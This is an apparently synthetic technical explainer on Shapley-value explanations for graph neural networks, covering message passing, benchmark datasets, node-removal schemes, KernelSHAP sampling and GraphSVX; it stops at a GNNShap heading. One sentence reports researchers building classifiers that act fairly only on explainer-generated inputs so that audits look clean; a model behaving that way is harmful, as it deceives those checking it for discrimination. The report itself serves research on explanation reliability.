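# Explaining graph neural networks with cooperative game values and tree search

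## How graph neural networks predict and how game theory divides credit

A graph neural network (GNN) takes in a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges between them, and predicts something about the whole graph or one of its nodes. Molecules, social networks and parsed sentences can all be represented as graphs. Each node starts with a list of numbers, called its features, which the network repeatedly updates using the features of neighbouring nodes. Like most neural networks, GNNs do not explain their predictions. For example, a trained model may predict a 90% probability that a molecule causes mutations in bacteria without indicating which atoms led to that prediction.

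One family of explanation methods uses cooperative game theory, which studies how to split a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The parts of the graph are the players, and the model's output is the payoff. Some of these methods, such as GraphSVX and GStarX, give each node a score. SubgraphX scores whole connected pieces of the graph and searches for the best one with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique better known from programs that play board games. Understanding any of these methods requires knowing how a GNN turns a graph into a number and how the Shapley value splits a number among players.

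### Message passing and the receptive field

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of a single procedure, which they named message passing. In each layer, every node $v$ collects a message from each neighbour $w$, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own features:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Bigl(h_v,\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})\Bigr)$$

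Here $h_v$ is the features of node $v$ before the layer, $h_v^{\text{new}}$ is its features afterwards, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ is the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as whether a chemical bond is single or double. Training determines the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, which can differ from layer to layer.

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (NO₂) attached. The group's nitrogen is bonded to the ring and to two oxygens. In the molecule's graph, atoms are nodes and bonds are edges, and we can leave out the hydrogens. Suppose, for simplicity, that each atom's features are just counts of (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen), and that each layer adds the neighbours' counts to the atom's own. The nitrogen starts at (0, 1, 0). After one layer it holds (1, 1, 2), since its neighbours are one carbon and two oxygens. Each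 oxygen goes from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1) in the first layer and to (1, 2, 3) in the second. Its carbon count rises to 1 in the second layer because information about the ring has reached it through the nitrogen. (The counts run too high because features also travel back along the bonds they came from.) A real GNN multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function in every layer, but the features travel in the same way.

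After $L$ layers, a node's features can depend only on nodes within $L$ steps of it, which make up its receptive field. With three layers, a common depth in this literature, the receptive field of one oxygen in nitrobenzene holds six of the nine atoms: itself, the nitrogen, the other oxygen, the carbon that carries the nitro group and that carbon's two neighbours in the ring. The other three carbons cannot affect the oxygen's final features. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about masking, and several methods use it to avoid computations whose results are already known.

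The experiments repeatedly use three kinds of GNN, which differ mainly in how they combine the features of a node's neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum whose weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) uses an unweighted sum.

### From node features to a prediction

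For graph classification, where the label belongs to the whole molecule, a step called the readout pools the features of all nodes into one list. The result must not depend on how the atoms are numbered, so the readout uses an operation such as the sum, mean or maximum. An output layer then turns the pooled list into one raw score per class (a logit), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

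In node classification, the label belongs to a single node. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a GNN that predicts which sport a person in a social network will take up. It predicts basketball for someone with many friends who enjoy ball games. The model uses the final features of the target node, without pooling. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can therefore treat node classification as graph classification on a smaller graph, the target's receptive field, with a readout that selects the target.

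In node classification, only the target node's receptive field can affect the prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph. In graph classification, every atom feeds the readout, so every atom is a candidate for the explanation. Even two atoms too far apart to exchange messages can jointly affect the output if the pooling or output layer is nonlinear. For example, under a maximum readout, a second nitro group may add nothing to the large values that the first already supplies.

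### What an explanation has to identify

The task is as follows: given a trained GNN and one input graph, say which nodes or which subgraph produced the output. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call this instance-level explanation, as opposed to describing what a model looks for in general. Many of the same researchers made the task precise for subgraphs a few months later. For Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, the explanation of a graph $G$ is the connected subgraph with the highest score among those below a size limit:

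$$G^* = \arg\max_{|G_i| \le N_{\min}} \text{Score}(f, G, G_i)$$

where $f$ is the GNN and, despite its name, $N_{\min}$ is the largest size they allow. Zhang and colleagues instead score each node separately and keep the highest-scoring share of them, which need not be connected. Either way, nearly everything depends on the scoring function.

A good explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what the model's output depends on, whether or not a human expert would have chosen the same parts. Chemists know that nitro groups tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and researchers often treat those groups as the right answer when they explain a GNN trained to predict mutagenicity. Zhang and colleagues describe a molecule for which their method selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. When they kept just those oxygens, the GNN assigned a higher probability to "mutagenic" than when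 they kept the complete groups. A chemist would call that explanation incomplete, but the nitrogen seems to have been unnecessary for this model's prediction. One molecule proves little about GNNs in general, but this example makes agreement with chemistry a doubtful test of an explanation.

Experts' answers are also open to dispute. Yuan and colleagues count it as a success when SubgraphX highlights a carbon ring in a mutagenic molecule, because chemists have also linked rings to mutagenicity. Zhang and colleagues object that rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they cannot help a model tell the two apart. This is why most comparisons rely on fidelity, which measures how the model's own output changes when one removes the explanation from the graph or keeps only the explanation.

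### The data sets

Five data sets supply most of the test cases. All five are for graph classification.

| Data set | What one graph is | What the label says | Graphs | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | a nitro compound | whether it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* | 188 | 17.9 |
| BBBP | a molecule | whether it can cross the blood-brain barrier | 2,039 | 24.1 |
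| BACE | a molecule | a yes-or-no result for binding to the human enzyme β-secretase 1 | 1,513 | 34.0 |
| Graph-SST2 | a sentence | positive or negative sentiment | 70,042 | 10.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | a synthetic graph | which of two shapes it contains | 1,000 | 25 |

MUTAG is small and imbalanced, with 125 mutagenic compounds and 63 that have little or no effect, according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph-based methods in chemistry. The current versions of BBBP and BACE come from *MoleculeNet* (2017), a benchmark collection for machine learning on molecules.

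Yuan and colleagues built Graph-SST2 for their survey because far more people can judge an explanation of a sentence than one of a molecule. Each sentence is a graph whose nodes are words and whose edges are the grammatical links found by a parser. The language model BERT provides 768 features for each word.

All nodes in BA-2Motifs have identical features, so a GNN can predict the label only from the graph's structure. Each graph consists of a random 20-node base attached to a five-node motif, which is either a ring or a "house" (a square with a roof). The base is generated by the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The motif is the natural candidate for the correct explanation, although a trained GNN may not rely on all of it.

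Two discrepancies can mislead readers comparing papers. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced BA-2Motifs, gives the dataset's size as 800 graphs in the text and 1,000 in a table. Later work, including *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), gives 1,000. The 2020 paper also uses the name MUTAG for a different collection, of 4,337 molecules, so its "MUTAG" results are not comparable with those on the 188 compounds.

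### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set of players $N$ and a value function $v$. Any subset $S$ of the players is a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the payoff it achieves by itself. For a GNN, the players are parts of the graph (for now, single nodes), and $v(S)$ is the model's output for the predicted class when only the nodes in $S$ are present. The output can be a probability, as in Zhang and colleagues, or a logit, as in Muschalik and colleagues. By convention, the empty coalition is worth 0. A GNN usually gives some output even for an empty graph, so one subtracts that baseline from every $v(S)$, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

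A small example makes the definitions concrete. Let nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a path, with an edge between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. Writing $v(12)$ for the value of the coalition of nodes 1 and 2, suppose the model gives

- $v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0$
- $v(12) = 0.3$, $v(13) = 0.3$, $v(23) = 0$
- $v(123) = 0.9$

One way to divide the 0.9 among the nodes is to score each by its value alone, but then all three get zero. Another is to remove each node from the full graph and record the drop. Node 1 then scores $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$, while nodes 2 and 3 score $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ each. These scores add up to 2.1, more than twice the 0.9, because each node gets full credit for what it achieved jointly with the others. This second rule can also give too little credit. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the prediction, removing one group changes nothing, so both groups score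 zero. Zhang and colleagues reject both rules because neither captures how nodes interact.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, deals with the problem by looking at every coalition a player could join. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions:

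$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of players. The weights come from imagining that the players arrive one at a time, in random order. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ different orders and the remaining players can arrive after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $n!$ orders in all. So the weight is the probability that $i$ arrives to find exactly the coalition $S$. Put differently, every coalition size gets the same total weight, and coalitions of the same size share it equally.

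With three players, node 1 can join a coalition of size 0, 1 or 2, and each size has a total weight of 1/3. Two coalitions have size 1, so they get 1/6 each.

| Nodes already present | Marginal contribution of node 1 | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $v(1) - v(\emptyset) = 0$ | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | $v(12) - v(2) = 0.3$ | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | $v(13) - v(3) = 0.3$ | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | $v(123) - v(23) = 0.9$ | 1/3 | 0.30 |

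The products add up to $\phi_1 = 0.40$. Node 2 contributes 0.3 when it joins node 1, nothing when it joins node 3 or arrives first, and $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ when it joins both, so $\phi_2 = 0.3/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.25$. The sum for node 3 has the same terms, so $\phi_3 = 0.25$.

### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

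- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the full coalition. In the example, $0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who make the same contribution to every coalition of the others get the same share. Nodes 2 and 3 are such a pair.
- **Linearity:** if one combines two games by a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way. When two GNNs vote by averaging their outputs, a node's share in the joint prediction is the average of its shares in the two separate ones.
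- **Null player:** a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero. A fourth node with no effect on the output would get nothing, and the other three would keep their shares.

Yuan and colleagues write that these axioms can guarantee "the correctness and fairness of the explanations". That seems too strong, because the axioms only constrain how to divide a given $v$. They have no bearing on whether $v$ describes the model well or whether the symmetry condition suits a graph.

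The example shows a problem with symmetry. The formula ignores the edges, so node 2, in the middle of the path, gets the same share as node 3, at its end. Zhang and colleagues object especially to the 1/6 that the formula gives to node 1 joining node 3, because no edge connects them when node 2 is absent. Two alternatives from game theory, the Myerson value and the Hamiache-Navarro value, use the edges and give that pairing no credit of its own. This may not be an improvement. If the model really outputs 0.3 for nodes 1 and 3 without node 2, as a nonlinear readout allows, that output is part of the model's behavior, and a faithful explanation needs a reason to discard it.

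The exact formula is hard to compute for larger graphs because it needs $v$ for every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. Each one requires its own run of the GNN on an altered graph. The path has 8 coalitions, while a molecule with 18 atoms, about the average for MUTAG, has 262,144.

How the graph is altered also matters. Computing $v(13)$ requires running the GNN without node 2, but a GNN has no built-in way to mark a node as absent. Deleting node 2 and its edges stops nodes 1 and 3 from exchanging messages, while blanking out only its features leaves the path between them open. The two procedures can give different values of $v(13)$, and so different Shapley values for the same prediction.

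## What it means to remove a node

A coalition's value is undefined until someone chooses what the GNN receives in place of the absent players. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) describes the replacement features and the removal scheme as modelling decisions that define the game. Four explainers each make these decisions differently. They include GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, and *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024), which explains predictions about single nodes by scoring edges.

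| Method | Players | What the GNN receives for coalition $S$ | Output used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | nodes and one subgraph | the whole graph, with the features of absent nodes set to zero | probability |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | nodes | the whole graph, with absent nodes carrying the average features of its nodes | logit |
| GStarX | nodes | only the nodes in $S$ and the edges between them | probability minus a constant |
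| GNNShap | edges | all the nodes, but only the edges in $S$ | prediction for the target node |

In node classification, however, SubgraphX never zeroes the target node. GNNShap also keeps the target's features, so the value of the empty coalition is the GNN's prediction without any information from neighbours. The scores therefore divide only what the neighbourhood adds to that prediction. If the GNN classifies a node mostly by its own features, the edges will have small scores.

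### The same nitro group under three schemes

Without the ring, the nitro group of nitrobenzene is a path from one oxygen through the nitrogen to the other oxygen. Suppose a GNN has one layer, in which each atom adds its neighbours' oxygen counts to its own. The readout takes the largest count, $m$, and outputs $\max(0, m-1)$. In the intact group, the nitrogen ends with a count of 2, so the output is 1.

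Zero-filling the nitrogen's features changes nothing, because its oxygen count is already 0 and its edges stay. Deleting the nitrogen disconnects the two oxygens, so the output falls to 0. Using mean features counts every absent atom as two-thirds of an oxygen, the average over the three atoms.

| Atoms present | Zero-filling | Mean features | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nitrogen | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
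| one oxygen | 0 | 4/3 | 0 |
| nitrogen and one oxygen | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| both oxygens | 1 | 5/3 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each oxygen** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Shapley value of the nitrogen** | 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The nitrogen's score is zero, negative or equal to either oxygen's. Each is the unique Shapley value of its game, but the three games measure different things. Zero-filling shows that the model does not use the fact that the middle atom is nitrogen, while deletion shows that it needs an atom there to join the oxygens. The negative score means that the output would have been higher with a partly-oxygen atom in the nitrogen's place. If edges are the players, as in GNNShap, the nitrogen gets no score and the two bonds get 1/2 each.

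Real GNNs are also sensitive to the choice of replacement features. Heidari and Rabusseau computed every coalition value for small molecules (at most 20 atoms) from the larger mutagenicity collection, using 30 molecules for each baseline. The standard deviation of the values averaged 0.20 with mean features and 0.24 with zeros. Setting every feature of an absent atom to one, which describes an atom of all 14 types at once, raised the average to 6.45. Mean features and zeros may still give particular atoms different scores, since the values in two games can have the same spread even when the atoms' contributions differ.

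### Probability, logit and the constant

The choice of output can reverse a ranking. Suppose a GNN chooses between two classes, and the logit of the other class is always 0. Node 1 alone gives the predicted class a logit of 1, and node 2 alone gives 0. Together with node 3, node 1 gives 4 and node 2 gives 6. In a three-player game, the gap between the Shapley values of nodes 1 and 2 is half the sum of these two differences:

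$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(13) - v(23)\bigr]$$

In logits, the gap is $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$, so node 2 ranks higher. As probabilities, the four values are 0.731, 0.500, 0.982 and 0.998, so the gap becomes about $+0.11$ and node 1 ranks higher. The ranking changes because even a large rise in the logit barely changes a probability that is already close to 1.

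Muschalik and colleagues use logits because contributions add up naturally on that scale. Probabilities have the advantage that users see them and fidelity scores usually measure them. Either scale is reasonable, but a score on one is of little use for predicting a score on the other.

GStarX also subtracts a constant $c$, the average probability that the GNN gives the predicted class across the data set. For a model that predicts "mutagenic" on MUTAG, $c$ would be roughly two-thirds. Zhang and colleagues set the value of the empty coalition to 0 separately, so $c$ is subtracted from the value of every coalition except the empty one. Under the Shapley value, this would lower the score of each of the $n$ nodes by $c/n$ without changing their ranking.

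GStarX uses the Hamiache-Navarro value, however, which passes around the surplus that a coalition $S$ produces with a neighbour $j$:

$$p(j,S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(j)$$

Subtracting $c$ from all three terms raises every surplus by $c$, and nodes with more neighbours share in more of these surpluses. On a path of three nodes, applying the rule repeatedly until it converges lowers each end node's score by $c/2$ and leaves the middle node's unchanged. Because $c$ is an average over a data set, changing the data set can change the ranking of nodes even for the same GNN and molecule.

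### Altered graphs and the training data

An atom with all-zero features does not correspond to any element, and one with average features is a mixture of several. Deleting atoms can leave fragments that are not molecules. The GNN outputs a number for each of these inputs, but it was trained on intact molecules, so a drop in the output may reflect damage to the graph more than the loss of the node's contribution.

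This objection is older than GNN explainers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a table whose third column is always the product of the first two. To value the first two columns without the third, the explainer has to fill the third with an unrelated number. The model then has to extrapolate to a row that never occurs, and its output becomes part of the explanation of a real row.

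*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model with no errors on real data can still get badly misleading Shapley values because of how it behaves on other inputs. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this deliberately. They built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that an explainer generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

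Yuan and colleagues chose zero-filling because graphs are "very sensitive to structural changes". Muschalik and colleagues similarly keep the edges because a GNN adapts to the shapes of the graphs it trains on and performs poorly on isolated pieces. Heidari and Rabusseau provide some indirect evidence for these choices. They fitted a compact approximation to both kinds of game on 15 small molecules. It recovered the interactions between pairs of atoms less accurately when they deleted nodes (a cosine similarity of 0.886 with the exact values) than when they replaced features (0.991). They attribute the difference to deletion changing the routes that messages take, which makes the value function less smooth.

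The argument for deleting a node instead of setting its features to zero is that a zero-filled node can still relay messages, and a GCN still counts it as a neighbour when weighting them. This matters most for BA-2Motifs, where the classes differ only in their wiring. Zero-filling the nodes of a house-shaped motif leaves all its edges in place. For a model that relies on structure, deleting nodes or switching off edges better represents their absence, even though the resulting graphs are more unusual.

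Deleting a node may do less harm in text than in chemistry, because a sentence missing one word often still reads as a sentence, whereas setting a word's BERT features to zero gives a vector that corresponds to no word. The best scheme therefore probably depends on the data and the model. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that different schemes may bring out different aspects of a GNN and leave the question to future work. Until it is settled, an explanation that stays much the same under different schemes deserves more trust than one that changes. Fidelity scores also depend on the scheme, because computing them involves removing nodes.

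One could instead fill the gaps realistically, by averaging the model's output over real inputs that contain the coalition. Kumar and colleagues object that this requires a separate probability distribution for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, and that these distributions describe the data more than the model. They add that it gives credit to features the model ignores if those features predict ones it uses. Some researchers want this, for example to detect a feature that stands in for race, while others consider it a paradox.

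Realistic filling also makes the scores depend on the list of players. Suppose feature A contributes nothing alone and 0.6 once B is known, so its Shapley value is 0.3. If we add a feature C that always equals B, A joins after B or C in two-thirds of the orders instead of half, and its value rises to 0.4, although the model's predictions have not changed. Hydrogens probably cause this problem in molecules. The other atoms and their bonds largely determine where the hydrogens are, so including hydrogens as players could change the scores of everything else.

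### Whether the axioms make an explanation correct

The nitro group tests the claim by Yuan and colleagues that the axioms guarantee correct explanations. The values in all three columns satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but the nitrogen's share differs between them. The null-player axiom gives the nitrogen zero under zero-filling. Under deletion, no atom is a null player, so the axiom does not apply. Efficiency makes the shares add up to 1 in two of the games and to 0 in the mean-feature game, because a group made entirely of average atoms already has an output of 1.

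Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms, in particular additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. Without additivity the Shapley value is no longer unique, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Additivity suits models that are sums. In a linear model with independent features, for example, each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. But for a product of independent features that average zero, every coalition except the full one is worth 0. Each of the $d$ features then gets $1/d$ of the output, even if one is a thousand times larger than the rest. The deletion game on the nitro group has the same form, so the score of one third for each atom shows only that the model needs all three.

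A correct score can also mislead readers. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x = 1$, the output reaches its maximum of 2, and the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. Any change to $x$ would then lower the output, even though the positive Shapley value might suggest increasing $x$. Similarly, a high score for a nitro group does not establish that replacing the group would make the molecule safer. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley explanations but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

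### Credit for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-workers make a harsher criticism of SHAP, the best-known tool for Shapley explanations. SHAP sets $v(S)$ to the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary. The researchers call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values determine the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise.

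Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on whether feature 2 is 1 or 0. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone fixes the prediction, so feature 2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalition values are

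$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \quad v(1) = 1, \quad v(2) = \tfrac{5}{4}, \quad v(12) = 1$$

Feature 1 adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2, which is irrelevant, adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4 and it gets all the credit.

GNN explainers usually fill in one fixed baseline instead of averaging over inputs, but this does not avoid the problem. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the values become −1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1. Feature 1 then gets 1/2, and the irrelevant feature 2 gets 1.

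*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions of any number of variables, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same fault. These results don't establish how often this happens in trained networks. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva list two likely objections, that other definitions of the Shapley value exist and that their example classifiers are few and should come from practice. They reply to the first that their definition is the well-established one.

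In another defence of SHAP, researchers acknowledge the criticisms but cite the tool's contributions to discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote them, reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is fair, although successful predictions based on SHAP would be some evidence in its favour.

The force of the example depends on what a score should measure. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features. Learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so feature 2 reasonably gets credit. But that credit is a bad guide to what guarantees the prediction, which users of explanations often want to know.

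The critics have changed their diagnosis. In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called every tool based on Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed new value functions and a simple change to the SHAP tool, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the choice of value function. Létoffé and colleagues recommend a value function in which $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0, which is the correct result.

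Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that uses the repaired value function, on ten tabular data sets and one of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two tools agreed about the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their claim of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Mean agreement was close to 0 for the digits and at most 0.21 on five of the tabular sets, but it reached about 0.7 and 0.84 on two others. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better unless one already accepts their definition of relevance.

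For a GNN, the repair still depends on what it means to remove a node, because checking whether a coalition guarantees the prediction requires specifying what the other nodes can become. Suppose the simple model above predicts "mutagenic" whenever its output is above 0. If absent atoms can turn into any element but keep their bonds, the two oxygens are enough to guarantee the prediction, and they get 1/2 each, as they did with zero-filling. If absent atoms can also disappear, only the complete group is enough, and all three atoms get 1/3, as they did with deletion.

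## Shapley values for single nodes and edges: sampling and exact computation

Computing exact Shapley values takes one run of the GNN for every coalition, or about a billion runs for a molecule with 30 atoms. GraphSVX and GNNShap run the GNN on only a sample of coalitions and estimate the values by regression. GraphSHAP-IQ computes the values exactly with far fewer runs, but only for GNNs that meet certain conditions.

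### Estimation by regression

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which players are present. For the three-node path, the mask (1, 1, 0) stands for the coalition of nodes 1 and 2. The estimation has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of masks.
2. For each mask $z$, alter the graph accordingly, run the GNN and record the output $v(z)$.
3. Fit a simple stand-in model, called a linear surrogate, to these outputs by weighted least squares: $g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_n z_n$.
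4. Read the coefficient $\phi_i$ as the Shapley value of player $i$.

The weights in the third step make this work. A mask with $s$ of the $n$ players present gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the surrogate has to match those two outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee introduced the estimator as KernelSHAP in 2017. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts their proof that the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values when all $2^n$ masks are used.

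*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) derives the Shapley formula for graphs from the least-squares solution. In the solution for player $j$, a coalition of size $s$ has weight $(s-1)!\,(n-s)!/n!$ if it contains $j$, and $-s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$ if it does not. Pairing each coalition without $j$ with the same coalition plus $j$ gives the Shapley formula.

The three-node path is small enough to check by hand. Apart from the empty and full masks, there are six masks, and all of them have weight 1/3. The task is therefore to minimize

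$$\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2 + \phi_3^2 + (0.3 - \phi_1 - \phi_2)^2 + (0.3 - \phi_1 - \phi_3)^2 + (\phi_2 + \phi_3)^2$$

subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 0.9$. The solution is 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, the Shapley values from before. The surrogate itself fits badly. It predicts 0.65 for nodes 1 and 2 together, when the model gives 0.3. With every mask included, a bad fit does not make the coefficients wrong. It only means that a sum of separate node scores describes this model poorly.

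Leaving out masks can cause errors, whose size depends on how the players interact. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the output is a sum of the players' individual contributions, the estimate is exact once the sampled masks differ enough to determine every coefficient. About as many well-chosen masks as players would then be enough. The more the output depends on combinations of players, the more the estimate depends on which masks are sampled.

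### Why coalition sizes matter

Suppose we fit the surrogate for the three-node path using only the empty, full and single-node masks. Each single node has an output of 0, so the fit splits the 0.9 evenly, giving each node 0.3 and missing node 1's lead. Replacing the single-node masks with the two-node masks gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which exaggerates that lead. We need masks of both sizes to get the correct scores.

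In larger graphs, the weights are much higher for masks that keep very few or nearly all of the nodes. For a molecule of 18 atoms, a mask with one atom has 12,870 times the weight of a mask with nine. But there are 48,620 nine-atom masks and only 18 single-atom masks, so the single-atom masks together have less than five times the total weight of the nine-atom masks. A sampler that ignores the middle sizes therefore leaves out a good part of the regression's total weight.

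KernelSHAP usually draws a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$ and then a random coalition of that size, as *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes. With 18 atoms, about 31% of the draws have size 1 or 17, although only 36 such coalitions exist. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) note in *RelShap* that the plain Monte Carlo estimator and the newer Leverage SHAP draw all sizes about equally often. All three methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the choice affects only the size of the error for a given number of model calls.

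Adding the complement of every sampled mask, with the present and absent players swapped, takes little extra computation and improves the estimates. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, it reduces their variance significantly. On the path, for example, node 1 adds nothing when it arrives first and 0.9 when it arrives last. The mask with only node 1 captures the first contribution, and its complement captures the second.

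### GraphSVX: nodes and features together

GraphSVX explains the prediction for a single target node. Its players are the other nodes and the target's own features. In a citation network, for example, it can divide the credit for a paper's predicted topic between the words in the paper and the papers linked to it. GraphSVX removes a feature by replacing it with its average over the data set, and removes a node by cutting the node's edges.

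When edges are cut and a node three steps from the target is alone in its coalition, no path connects the two, so the node's influence seems to be zero. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it neutral features. Duval and Malliaros describe these as average features in their text, but their pseudocode copies the target node's features, which defines a different game.

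They tested the repair on synthetic graphs in which the correct explanation of a node is the small motif it belongs to, such as a ring attached to a tree. Accuracy measures how well the highest-scoring nodes match the motif. Restoring paths raised accuracy by 19% on average on the two tree-based data sets but had no effect on the other two, where most of the motif is the target's direct neighbors.

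GraphSVX then shrinks the problem by dropping the nodes outside the target's receptive field, whose Shapley values are zero, and the features that are close to their average value. When Duval and Malliaros kept the distant nodes in, they received 8% of the total credit on average. The correct share is zero, so the 8% is presumably estimation error and gives an idea of how noisy the other scores were.

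The next shortcut is more questionable. With $B$ features and $D$ nodes left, there are $2^{B+D}$ joint masks. GraphSVX instead tests combinations of features with no other nodes present, and combinations of nodes with all features present, for a total of $2^B + 2^D$. For ten of each, the number falls from about a million to 2,048. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations were identical in their tests, but they can differ. Suppose one feature and one neighbor each contribute nothing alone and 1 together. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each. GraphSVX gives the feature 0 because it tests the feature without the neighbor, and gives the neighbor 1 because it tests the neighbor with the feature present. The separation therefore credits every joint effect of features and neighbors to the neighbors.

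Even $2^D$ is usually too many, so GraphSVX uses a fixed number of samples. It takes 90% of them from the smallest and largest coalitions, because these have the highest weights. It goes through these coalitions size by size, and when too few samples remain to cover every coalition of a size, it chooses those whose members it has sampled least. The other 10% are random masks. Duval and Malliaros compared the accuracy of this sampler with that of four alternatives on the synthetic data. Two of the four were simpler versions of the same sampler, and they scored between the first two rows below.

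| Masks used | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX's sampler | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Random masks | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Nearly all masks | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The last row is odd because using nearly all masks should give nearly exact Shapley values, yet these match the motifs less well than estimates from a small sample. More samples could also make GraphSVX itself less accurate. On Tree-Cycles, its accuracy rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000. So the table is weak evidence that the sampler estimates Shapley values well. It seems to show instead that sampling almost-empty and almost-full coalitions works well for picking out planted motifs.

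Duval and Malliaros also report that the linear surrogate explained over 90% of the variance in the GNN's outputs on every task. This suggests that interactions were fairly weak, but most of the masks they tested produced very small or very large coalitions, so the result is less informative about medium-sized ones.

For graph classification, GraphSVX scores either the nodes or the features, but not both. It also can no longer drop nodes in advance, which is its main way of reducing computation. Muschalik and colleagues describe it in this setting as KernelSHAP applied to a GNN.

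### GNNShap: edges as players

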